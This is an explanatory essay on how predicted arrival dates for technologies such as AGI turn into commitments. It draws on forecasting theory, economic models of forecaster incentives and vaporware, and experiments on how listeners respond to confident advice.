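# Why predicted dates for transformative technology harden into commitments, and what shapes how they are announced

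## Forecasts, goals and promises

People who work on a new technology often say when it will arrive. They did so for fusion power and driverless cars, and in recent years the heads of artificial intelligence companies have done so for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A view about when a technology will arrive is called a timeline. People may state one as a date or as probabilities spread over many dates.

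Someone may offer a year as a guess, but after some months in headlines and budgets, it can become a deadline they have to meet or explain away. Understanding how this happens starts with what the speaker meant, because one short sentence can contain several different claims.

### Four meanings of "by 2028"

The sentence "we will have X by 2028" can be a forecast, a goal or a promise. Software engineers encountered this ambiguity long ago. Steve McConnell's *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art* distinguishes an estimate (a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost) from a target (something the business would like) and a commitment (a promise to deliver defined functions, at a stated quality, by a certain date). McConnell warns that executives who ask for an estimate often want a target or a commitment instead.

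If the speaker means a forecast, the sentence reports what they think will happen, ideally with a probability, such as a 70% chance that X exists by the end of 2028. If 2029 begins without X, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, since a 70% chance of X leaves a 30% chance of that outcome. The forecaster would have failed if things they rated at 70% happened only half the time, or if they missed on something they had called nearly certain. Forecasts can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI timelines, decided in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had previously left unclear whether they were allowing for a government slowdown. If a government does slow development, a late arrival will not refute their forecasts.

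A goal is a date the speaker is trying to meet. One of McConnell's examples is having a version ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. Wanting or even needing to meet the date does not make it achievable, and a speaker can honestly pursue a goal while giving it a 20% chance. OpenAI presented its date for an AI "research intern" as a goal. Missing a goal is disappointing, but it shows bad faith only if nobody seriously worked towards the date or the speaker knew from the start that it was out of reach.

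A promise gives someone else a claim on the speaker. It is broken if X is missing on the day or worse than agreed. Because being late has consequences, a prudent person adds slack before promising. Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing* gives the example of a girl at swimming practice who expects to be ready at 5:15. If her parent were going to drive off without her at the stated time, she might say 5:25.

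The predicted year may also be part of a scenario, a detailed story about the future, as in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Eli Lifland, who worked on that scenario, said on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *50* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give other people something to disagree with. A scenario writer therefore accepts that most details will turn out wrong. Picking the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. A writer who always picked the most likely event would leave out anything that strange, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

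A scenario fails if it was implausible when written, or if its causes do not lead to its effects. A missed date is weaker evidence against it, although a writer who also claims predictive accuracy invites readers to judge the scenario by its date.

"We will" can have any of the four meanings, and the speaker's position only sometimes shows which one is intended. An outsider who says "by 2028" is usually forecasting. The head of a company building X may be both forecasting and setting a goal, because the company's own effort affects when X arrives. Listeners then have to guess how much of the statement is belief and how much is ambition.

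### The likeliest year and the even-odds year

Even people who all intend their estimates as forecasts may mean different points in the range of possible outcomes. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 423 software developers in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four tasks, then asked what they had meant by their estimates. Thirty-seven percent had meant the hours they would need if they had no major problems, or almost no problems at all. Another 27% had meant the most likely number of hours, and 9% a number they were unlikely to exceed. Only 5% had meant a number they were equally likely to exceed or come in under. The remaining 22% could not say exactly, or meant something else. Developers at the same company differed in what they meant, and fewer than half said they always told the recipient which meaning they had used.

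For technology dates, two of these points cause most of the confusion. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The two differ in the following invented forecast, made at the start of 2026.

| Year | Chance that X arrives in that period | Chance that X has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
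| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 18% in all | 79% |
| After 2035, or never | 21% | |

The most likely single year is 2027, which makes it the mode. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which makes 2030 the median. This forecaster can sincerely say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "it's a coin flip by 2030", while also thinking there is a 79% chance that 2027 will end without X.

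The lopsided shape is normal because there is a limit to how early a project can finish, but not to how late. In Jørgensen's software example, the most likely effort is 90 to 110 person-months, the median is 110 to 130, and a manager who wants to be 85% sure of staying within budget should allow 130 to 150. Actual results from 42 Norwegian projects had the same long tail towards overruns. A manager who plans on the most likely figure will therefore overrun on average, even if nobody estimated badly.

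In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), the distribution has a mode in 2028 but only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median in 2030, and a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 25 years. Ord argues that shortening this to "four years" would mislead almost everyone, because people would hear "between three and five". Academics may hope that listeners take a named year as a median, but most listeners take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

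Kokotajlo's forecast has since changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

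Suppose 2027 ends without X and the forecaster behind the invented table has learned nothing else. The remaining 79% must be scaled up to 100%, which makes 2028 the most likely year, at about 16%, and moves the median to 2031. If 2028 also passes without X, 2029 becomes the most likely year. Anyone who heard only the most likely year each time would conclude that the forecaster says "next year" every year, as a salesman does. An honest forecaster can answer this by pointing to the full table, but only if it was public from the start.

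So a single year is a poor summary. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the distribution. For the table above, that could be "unlikely (about 20%) by the end of 2027, likely (about 80%) by the end of 2035". The table also shows how one person might honestly give three different years for the same technology: 2027 as a stretch goal, 2030 as an even-odds forecast, and 2035 as the earliest year they would promise.

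### What it takes to score a date

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts, either by counting or with a measure such as the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes. But a transformative technology arrives only once. If the technology appears in 2027, a forecaster who gave that year 16% and one who gave it 60% can both say they allowed for it. The second deserves more credit, but one event is little evidence of whether either is calibrated. Judges have to rely on the forecaster's smaller predictions, such as next year's test scores or revenues, and assume that skill at those carries over to the large one, though it may not.

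Scoring also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considering a question about a hit song created by AI, asked whether an AI voice singing human-written music would count, or human music built from AI-made loops. The commenter's estimate ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the answer.

The same problem is larger for AGI, where the forecast date depends heavily on the definition. The forecasting site Metaculus keeps two questions open, one on "weakly general" AI and one on "general" AI. In October 2026, the crowd's forecast was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the other, mostly because the criteria differ. According to the criteria reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, general AI must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine,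 and must also have general robotic abilities. The weak version has four tests. By February 2026, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of them as met, with only a classic Atari video game remaining, as Blockchain.News reported in *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

Without a definition, nobody can judge whether a forecast of "AGI by 2028" came true. Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* already counted the best current systems as AGI. Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, whether an AI could work out Einstein's theory of gravity from what physicists knew in 1911. A speaker who leaves the term undefined can claim success under the first standard or ask for more time under the second. Letting experts decide does not help much. One bettor on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* objected to having "industry experts" settle the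 outcome, arguing that they are biased, and asked for a pass-or-fail test instead.

There is a serious case against insisting on precise definitions. Ord deliberately forecasts something loose, AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, because that is the threshold that matters for planning. With a measurable substitute such as "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", forecasters spend their effort on the last 1%, including jobs that people might reserve for humans for legal reasons, which has little to do with how dangerous or useful the AI is. A loose definition seems right for someone deciding what to do with the next ten years, but it is harder to excuse in someone who publicly predicts a year and wants credit if the prediction comes true.

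### Hardening

A date hardens when it loses its stated uncertainty and becomes hard to revise. A date that has fully hardened is a commitment, meaning that other people hold the speaker to it, or speakers hold themselves to it, even if no one made a promise. Forecasts, goals and the years in scenarios can all become commitments.

A predicted date may harden into a commitment for at least three reasons. The speaker's reputation may come to depend on the date, so that changing it looks like an admission of poor judgment. Other people may make plans and spend money based on the date, so they lose something if it moves. Or people may drop the caveats as they repeat the forecast, until "a 21% chance by the end of 2027" becomes "2027".

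Either half of the definition can hold without the other. A company may keep every caveat in its documents but still find the date hard to change because it has signed contracts that depend on it. Newspapers may also keep printing a researcher's old date after the researcher has changed it without difficulty.

Predicted dates do not have to harden into commitments. Lifland's median year for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Three months later it moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland published the reasons for most of these changes. A chief executive who has raised money on the strength of a date would probably find it much harder to move that date back and forth.

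### Who announces dates, and why early ones are hard to read

Founders and chief executives get the most attention, and their dates directly affect hiring and fundraising. Researchers publish timelines as findings, and these timelines differ widely. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Investors need to estimate when a technology will make money. Governments set dates for their own programmes, as President Kennedy did for the Moon landing. Other people give dates as warnings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

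These groups overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented a team best known for its warnings, and one member was a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

When any of these people names an early date, they may be promoting something, sincerely mistaken, or right. People often suspect promotion. One reader, commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, argues that AI company chiefs have such strong incentives that their timelines are weak evidence, however able the chiefs are. Early dates can also be sincere mistakes. In 2021 Lifland was discounting short timelines because people who already expect AI soon are the most likely to go into AI and AI safety. Such a group could lean early even if every member reported an honest belief.

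The early date may be correct. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that the Metaculus median for general AI was 50 years away in 2020 and was 2033 in February 2026. By early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030. Someone who predicted 2030 in 2020 sounded extreme then but is now close to the Metaculus estimate. But Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), thinks people are updating too quickly, and argues that recent evidence of faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match experts in every other field.

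A predicted date can be promotional, sincere and correct all at once. Promotion and sincerity concern the speaker's motives and beliefs, while correctness depends on what happens in the world. A founder can name 2028 to please investors, believe it, and turn out to be right, and a researcher with nothing to sell can be off by decades. When 2028 comes, people will know whether X arrived, given a definition of X, but not why the speaker chose that year.

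## Economic models of why people announce dates

To explain why people announce dates, economists assume that a forecaster wants something in particular, such as a reputation, publicity or customers. They work out which forecast would serve that aim best, then compare it with what real forecasters publish. Most of their data come from predictions of economic growth and from software releases, where outcomes arrive often enough to measure how often forecasts are wrong.

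### Looking well informed, or winning

Suppose most experts expect a technology to arrive in 2040, and everyone knows this. One forecaster has private evidence that, on its own, points to 2030. If the private evidence and the shared opinion are equally reliable, the forecaster's honest estimate is 2035. A forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy would presumably announce that date.

In 2006 the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed why forecasters might not announce the date they actually expect. Suppose the shared opinion is that a technology will arrive in 2040, while a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030. Giving the two equal weight, the forecaster expects 2035. The audience already knows the shared opinion, so it judges the forecaster on the private evidence. If it assumes the forecaster is honest, it can work back from an announcement of 2035 to private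 evidence of 2030. But the forecaster expects that evidence to turn out five years too early, and would look more accurate if the audience thought it had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, the forecaster has to announce a date halfway between 2035 and 2040. A forecaster who wants to look accurate therefore announces a date closer to the shared opinion than the one they expect.

An alert audience will expect this shading. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012), the forecaster can then credibly convey only the direction of the private evidence ("earlier than you think"), not its strength. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, because the words benefit the speaker only through what listeners infer about the speaker. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People reported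 more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but some of their other behaviour did not fit the theory.

Forecasters have the opposite incentive, to move away from the crowd, if only the most accurate one wins anything. A forecaster's best guess is the most likely to be right, but many others will make similar guesses and would share the prize. Announcing a slightly different date barely reduces the chance of being right but noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. Under the formula in Marinovic and colleagues' chapter, the forecaster in the example would announce about 2034 in a large contest, a year earlier than they believe.

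Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model with both motives to 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that honest forecasters would have given their private information a weight of about 0.13, while the actual forecasters gave it 0.27. A contest would produce that kind of exaggeration, but they acknowledge that overconfidence would too, since people who overrate their own evidence give it too much weight even when they aren't competing.

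A more basic difficulty in using these models to explain early technology dates is that neither motive favours early dates over late ones. A forecaster whose private evidence pointed to 2050 would exaggerate towards 2050. Forecasts would lean consistently in one direction only if the payoff depended on the direction. Stock analysts have such a payoff, because their employers may want business from the companies they cover. Marinovic and colleagues cite research finding that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy.

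### Paid for publicity

Forecasters may publish different numbers even when they hold the same beliefs. Laster, Bennett and Geoum model this in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. In their model, all forecasters have the same information, and employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which is shared among those who name the right number. If only publicity counts, the share of forecasters who choose each number matches the probability that it is right.

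Suppose 100 forecasters all accept the same invented forecast as before, with a 16% chance that X arrives in 2027 and a 5% chance for 2026. Sixteen of them will name 2027 and five will name 2026. Each of the sixteen has a 16% chance of winning a sixteenth of the prize, and each of the five has a 5% chance of winning a fifth. Either choice has an expected value of 1% of the prize, so nobody has a reason to switch years. A journalist who surveyed the group would report that experts are deeply divided, even though they all accept the same forecast.

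Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. They expected independent consultants, who need publicity, to stray furthest from the average forecast, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to stray least. The independents differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points and the industrial companies by 0.37. But the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below the average. Straying also reduced accuracy, and only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the average forecast over the whole period.

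The study's account of the press seems more relevant to technology dates than its mathematics. *Business Week* ran a profile, with photograph, of the previous year's best forecaster, and reporters had little reason to draw attention to the worst. A bold forecast could therefore bring much good publicity and little bad. Laster and colleagues also discuss a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists who want a range of views keep calling the same permanent optimist or pessimist, whether or not that person turns out to be right. This probably fits a technology that arrives only once better than the contest does, since journalists can keep calling forecasters before it arrives, when nobody can yet have won the contest.

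Owen Lamont, an economist who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation". He tested this idea on the *Business Week* survey in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate, which would not be expected if they were only trying to be accurate. According to Laster and colleagues, Lamont also found that unconventional forecasts were more common among forecasters whose firms were named after them.

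*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and the results contradicted his. The Philadelphia survey is anonymous, so its forecasters have no public image to protect, which might explain the difference. But if publicity makes forecasters scatter, anonymous forecasts should be closer together, and Marinovic and colleagues found them even more scattered than the named ones. One possible reason they mention is that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for the public. The evidence that economists distort forecasts to help their careers is therefore suggestive, but it does not fit the theory neatly.

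### Products announced before they exist

A company that names a release date has a more direct motive, because customers may wait for the product. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that are worth more to each user when more people have compatible ones, such as operating systems. A better newcomer may never displace the established product, because the first people to switch have hardly anyone to share files with. If the newcomer's maker announces it in advance, some buyers wait for it, and the established product gains fewer users in the meantime. Even a truthful announcement can therefore decide which product survives. Farrell and Saloner concluded that this could raise or lower overall welfare.

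Other companies announce dates that they do not expect to meet. The software trade calls a product vaporware if it misses its announced date, usually by a long way. Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, used the term for deliberate false announcements and asked when they would be profitable. In Levy's model, two firms sell equivalent products, and buyers know that one of them will release an upgrade in period 3, 4 or 5, but not in which period. In the last period before the upgrade, buyers choose that firm's existing product because they want to be on its network when the upgrade arrives, so the firm can charge well above cost. Before then, competition keeps its profits at zero.

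A firm that cannot deliver until period 5 is tempted to announce period 3, because buyers who believe it will arrive in period 2 instead of period 4. When period 3 comes without an upgrade, buyers realise the announcement was false and become harder to convince. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm cashing in its reputation for honest announcements. A firm that nobody believes gains nothing by lying, so the temptation is greatest for firms with a good record.

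It is hard to establish how often companies use vaporware deliberately to keep competitors out of a market. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examined 123 important software products that companies announced before releasing them, between 1985 and 1995. Forty-seven percent were more than three months late, and the study concluded that some companies did use vaporware for this purpose. The delay rate alone cannot show intent, because software runs late for many other reasons. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% failed to finish on time, on budget or with all their features. Companies that honestly announced their internal schedules would therefore often have appeared to be announcing vaporware.

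Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 firms that had missed the date for introducing a product. Announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million. Firms lose this value when they admit that the date has moved, so they have a reason to put off admitting it.

Companies can also say nothing about their plans. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm deciding what to tell a possible competitor. In the model, a firm that forecasts the market well keeps quiet about a product it is building if it would gain little from telling customers. If customers' reactions are valuable enough, it announces its plans truthfully, even when it would face no later penalty for a false announcement.

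### A speaker choosing a date

In an invented example that combines these motives, a speaker thinks X is 20% likely to arrive within two years, 50% within four and 80% within eight. Announcing an earlier date brings a larger benefit, worth 12 for two years, 9 for four and 4 for eight, in arbitrary units. If X has not arrived by the announced date, the speaker loses L. The expected value of announcing a date is the benefit minus L times the chance of a miss.

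| | Two years | Four years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Benefit | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Net value if L = 5 | **8** | 6.5 | 3 |
| Net value if L = 12 | 2.4 | **3** | 1.6 |
| Net value if L = 20 | −4 | −1 | **0** |

As the penalty for a miss (L) grows, the best date to announce moves from two years to four at L = 10 and to eight at about L = 16.7, even though the speaker's beliefs stay the same. Above L = 20, announcing any date leaves the speaker worse off on average, so silence is best. At L = 5, the speaker announces a date that they think has an 80% chance of failing, which is fair only if they call it a goal.

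Speakers choose a date based on the penalty they expect to bear for missing it. A chief executive raises funds now, but by the time the date is missed years later, they may have left or the audience may have forgotten. If the full penalty is 12 but the speaker expects to escape it half the time, they will behave as if L were 6 and announce a timeline of two years.

A vague statement can be a better choice than any of the three dates. Suppose "in the coming years" brings a benefit of 3 but can never count as a miss. At L = 12 it is as good as the four-year date, and for any higher L it is the best choice. Harsher penalties could therefore lead people to announce more honest dates or fewer dates, depending on how much vagueness the audience will tolerate.

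Suppose the speaker has announced a date four years away, with L = 12, and then gets bad news that makes them think X is only 20% likely within four years and 70% likely within eight. Nobody would believe a new date earlier than the old one, so they can either keep the four-year date or move to eight. Moving the date carries a penalty R, which covers the embarrassment, the hostile questions and perhaps a fall in the share price.

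Keeping the old date is worth 9 − 0.8 × 12 = −0.6. Moving it is worth 4 − 0.3 × 12 − R, or 0.4 − R, so the speaker moves only if R is less than 1. If R is 2, they keep repeating a date that they now think has an 80% chance of failing, and outsiders cannot tell that their belief has changed. This is hardening in the strict sense, and it can happen without a false statement at the start.

The result depends on the benefit lasting only while the date stands, as it might if the speaker needs to keep raising money. Suppose instead that the speaker has already received the 9, cannot lose it, and would gain nothing more from either date. The expected loss is then 9.6 from keeping the date and 3.6 + R from moving it, so the speaker will move it if R is below 6. On this reasoning, a founder between funding rounds should find it easier to admit a delay than one in the middle of a round.

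### Who gains from which date

The numbers in the example are arbitrary, but real speakers have reasons to prefer one date over another. The table lists some possible reasons.

| Speaker | Possible gain from an early date | Possible gain from a late or vague date |
|---|---|---|
| Company seeking money or staff | Investors expect returns sooner, and recruits want to join before the breakthrough | No public miss to explain at the next funding round |
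| Company with rivals | Customers wait, and weaker rivals may give up | Strong rivals have less reason to hurry |
| Company dealing with government | Officials may support a project that looks close to success | Lawmakers see less need to regulate, and the public is less alarmed |
| Researcher | Press attention, and funding for urgent work | Colleagues see a careful scientist |
| Campaigner warning of danger | Policymakers attend to what is near | No false alarm to spoil the next warning |
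| Sceptic | Little, unless a short deadline sets up someone else's failure | Attention as the dissenting voice, and continued value for existing skills and products |

Companies appear several times because they talk to several audiences. An executive might tell investors that X could arrive within two years and tell legislators that it will probably take longer. Under the beliefs in the worked example, both statements are true, but each audience hears only the one that suits the company.

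When the people building a technology announce a date, the announcement may also change when the technology arrives. Engineers, suppliers and investors who expect it soon may put in the work and money that bring it sooner. Suppose announcing two years raises the chance of meeting that date from 20% to 30%, while announcing four years has no such effect. With L = 12, announcing two years is now worth 12 − 0.7 × 12 = 3.6, more than the 3 from announcing four years. A leader who picks the early date for this reason is coordinating people around a goal, but outsiders may find this hard to distinguish from hype, particularly because the announcement also attracts investment.

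People who warn of danger often worry much more about warning too late than too early. If governments need two years to prepare, a late warning could be disastrous, while preparing too early wastes some money. Someone with the beliefs in the example might sensibly tell officials to be ready within two years, even while thinking that X will probably take longer. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* similarly argues that economists whose forecasts look irrational may simply mind errors in one direction more than in the other. Standard tests have little ability to distinguish this preference from irrationality. A warning to be ready within two years becomes misleading when the campaigner or a newspaper leaves out the 20%.

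Warning early also carries risks. If the date passes without the predicted event, the campaigner may lose influence just when the danger is growing, which hurts the cause as well as the campaigner. An early warning can also help the companies it criticises by drawing investors' attention to them.

Sceptics also have incentives, though people discuss them less. Someone who says a technology is at least fifty years away will face no deadline during their career, and each year without it looks like a small confirmation. They can also become the person journalists regularly call for a pessimistic view. Some have skills or products that the technology would make worthless. However, a sceptic's mistake is obvious once the technology arrives, because only its definition is left to dispute, while an optimist whose date has passed can still ask for another year.

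### What listeners can infer

Having these incentives does not mean that a particular statement is biased. A second speaker might face the same benefits but sincerely think X is 90% likely within two years, 95% within four and 98% within eight. This speaker will announce two years for any L below 60. With L = 5, the doubtful speaker in the worked example also announces two years, and a critic could correctly say of either speaker that they benefit from an early date. With L = 12, the doubtful speaker switches to four years, while the sincere one still announces two.

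An announced date is therefore the strongest evidence of what the announcer believes when the announcer would suffer for missing it. If being wrong carries almost no penalty, listeners should hardly change their own estimate after hearing the date, but they also have no reason to conclude that it is false. Securities law exposes companies to penalties for some statements but protects many others.

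Incentives can also produce the kind of selection that made Lifland wary of short timelines in 2021. If investors prefer founders who sincerely expect a technology to arrive soon, those founders will get the funding and the public attention. Ordinary errors of judgment may also play a part. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* found that individual economic forecasters revise their predictions too far in response to news, and that non-professionals do the same. Non-professionals have much less to gain from publicity, so professional incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

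Listeners can also correct for an incentive they know about. If every founder names a date two years too early, investors can add two years. Marinovic and colleagues point out that in the model of forecasting contests, an observer who knows all the speaker's incentives can recover the honest estimate exactly. This correction also weakens the temptation to name an early date. If listeners' doubts reduce the benefit of the two-year date from 12 to 10 while the four-year date keeps its 9, the four-year date becomes the better choice even at L = 5, by 6.5 to 6.

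But discounting everyone's dates is unfair to honest speakers. If founders routinely take off two years, one who says 2030 and means it will sound like someone who expects 2032. That founder may start saying 2028 so that listeners infer 2030. Exaggerated dates could therefore persist even if they fool no one who knows about the discount, and people who don't know about it would take them at face value.

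Investors also have to know how large a correction to make, and their record on new products is poor. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of 208 vehicles that car makers announced in advance between 2001 and 2014. The stock market's first reaction correctly predicted how a vehicle would perform only 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as chance. The study measured how well the cars did, not whether they arrived on time, and investors might discount hype correctly on average but still be unable to pick the winners. Even so, these investors had plenty of practice because car makers launch new models every year, whereas investors in fusion or AGI may pay for several rounds of work before the first announced date arrives.

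## Experiments on confidence, public commitment and changing one's mind

The economic models assume that listeners reward announcements that sound certain and that speakers lose something by withdrawing them. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this in the laboratory, where they can control how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Their volunteers mostly guessed the weights of strangers, the movements of stocks or the finishing dates of their own essays, so applying the results to predicted dates for fusion or AGI takes some care.

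### Two advisers with the same record

Suppose two financial advisers expect the same stocks to rise, and 70% of those stocks do. The advisers picked equally well, but if one gave each stock a 70% chance of rising and the other gave each 95%, the first was well calibrated and the second was overconfident.

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone had college students compare two fictional advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 fictional stocks and got the same number right, yet two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Price and Stone proposed that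 people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

The rule is reasonable if confident people are more accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite earlier studies in which confidence and accuracy went together, while *Trust is a two way street* describes the relation as weak to nonexistent. Sah and her co-authors also mention another explanation for Price and Stone's result. People may simply like clear answers, and an extreme probability gives a clearer answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a stock will rise.

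Competition seems to make advisers more extreme. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a game run by the psychologist Don Moore, in which volunteers bought advice about people's weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or reject a single adviser.

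Joseph Radzevick and Moore reported experiments of this kind in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. Advisers were overconfident even without rivals, and their overconfidence helped them sell their advice, but competition made them more overconfident. A founder pitching to investors who will hear five other founders that week is much like the competing advisers, while a researcher with one long-standing funder is closer to the adviser without rivals.

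However, confidence favours late dates as much as early ones, as do the motives in the forecasting models. These experiments therefore help explain why a date loses its stated uncertainty, but not why it is early.

### Advice with a range attached

The largest set of experiments on whether listeners dislike uncertainty suggests that they do not. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of sports games, saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and then chose whether their own prediction or that guess would determine their bonus.

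Some participants saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points for two American football teams. Others saw the same guess plus a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In all but one of the 12 studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range. The difference was only about three percentage points, and it was statistically significant in five of the ten sports studies. Still, the samples were large enough that they should have shown it if ranges seriously put people off.

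Price and Stone's students seemed to want certainty, perhaps partly because they were choosing between two advisers. Gaertig and Simmons's participants were choosing between an adviser's estimate and their own, and a range helped them see when their own guess was far off. A speaker with no rival may lose nothing by saying "2030, with an 80% chance of somewhere between 2027 and 2045". If a rival just says "2028", the same speaker might lose the client, since Gaertig and Simmons cite evidence that people choose advisers with more precise estimates.

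Their ranges were also fairly narrow. A football score between 30 and 60 still gives listeners a usable idea of what will happen. Kokotajlo's distribution for human-level AI stretched beyond 25 years, and listeners might find a range that wide useless or evasive. Gaertig and Simmons also tested a forecast of US deaths from COVID-19 by 1 August 2020, but like the sports forecasts, it was for a date in the near future.

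Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers could seem more expert by being sure about some predictions and doubtful about others, even if this lowered their average confidence. A company that speaks with equal certainty about next year's model and the arrival of AGI may therefore impress a general audience more than a sceptical one.

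### After the prediction fails

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether overconfidence backfires. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and others found that confident witnesses lost more credibility than cautious ones when they turned out to be wrong. Sah and colleagues suspected that the studies' results differed because of how easily people could check whether someone was right. They asked participants, nearly all of them students, to estimate people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answers and unconfident ones 30% sure. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was right independently of how confident the adviser was.

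In the first experiment, 184 participants saw the true weight after each photograph. They rated the confident but inaccurate adviser lowest, at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for an adviser who was equally inaccurate but unsure. They rated the confident and accurate adviser 4.00 and the unsure but accurate one 3.67.

The second experiment had 377 participants in three groups. One group received free feedback about the adviser, one could buy it with lottery tickets, and one received none. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's answer on average, where 100% means adopting it completely.

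| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Moved towards confident adviser | Moved towards unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

With free feedback, the gap between the two advisers was not statistically significant, and people responded mainly to accuracy. Without feedback, they relied on confidence. Participants were also less likely to check a confident adviser, with 35% buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those who had an unconfident adviser.

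Anyone who takes the two percentages at face value should move further towards an adviser who claims to be 95% sure. The mistake is to trust the percentages when nobody has checked them. The participants who most needed to check them were the least inclined to do so.

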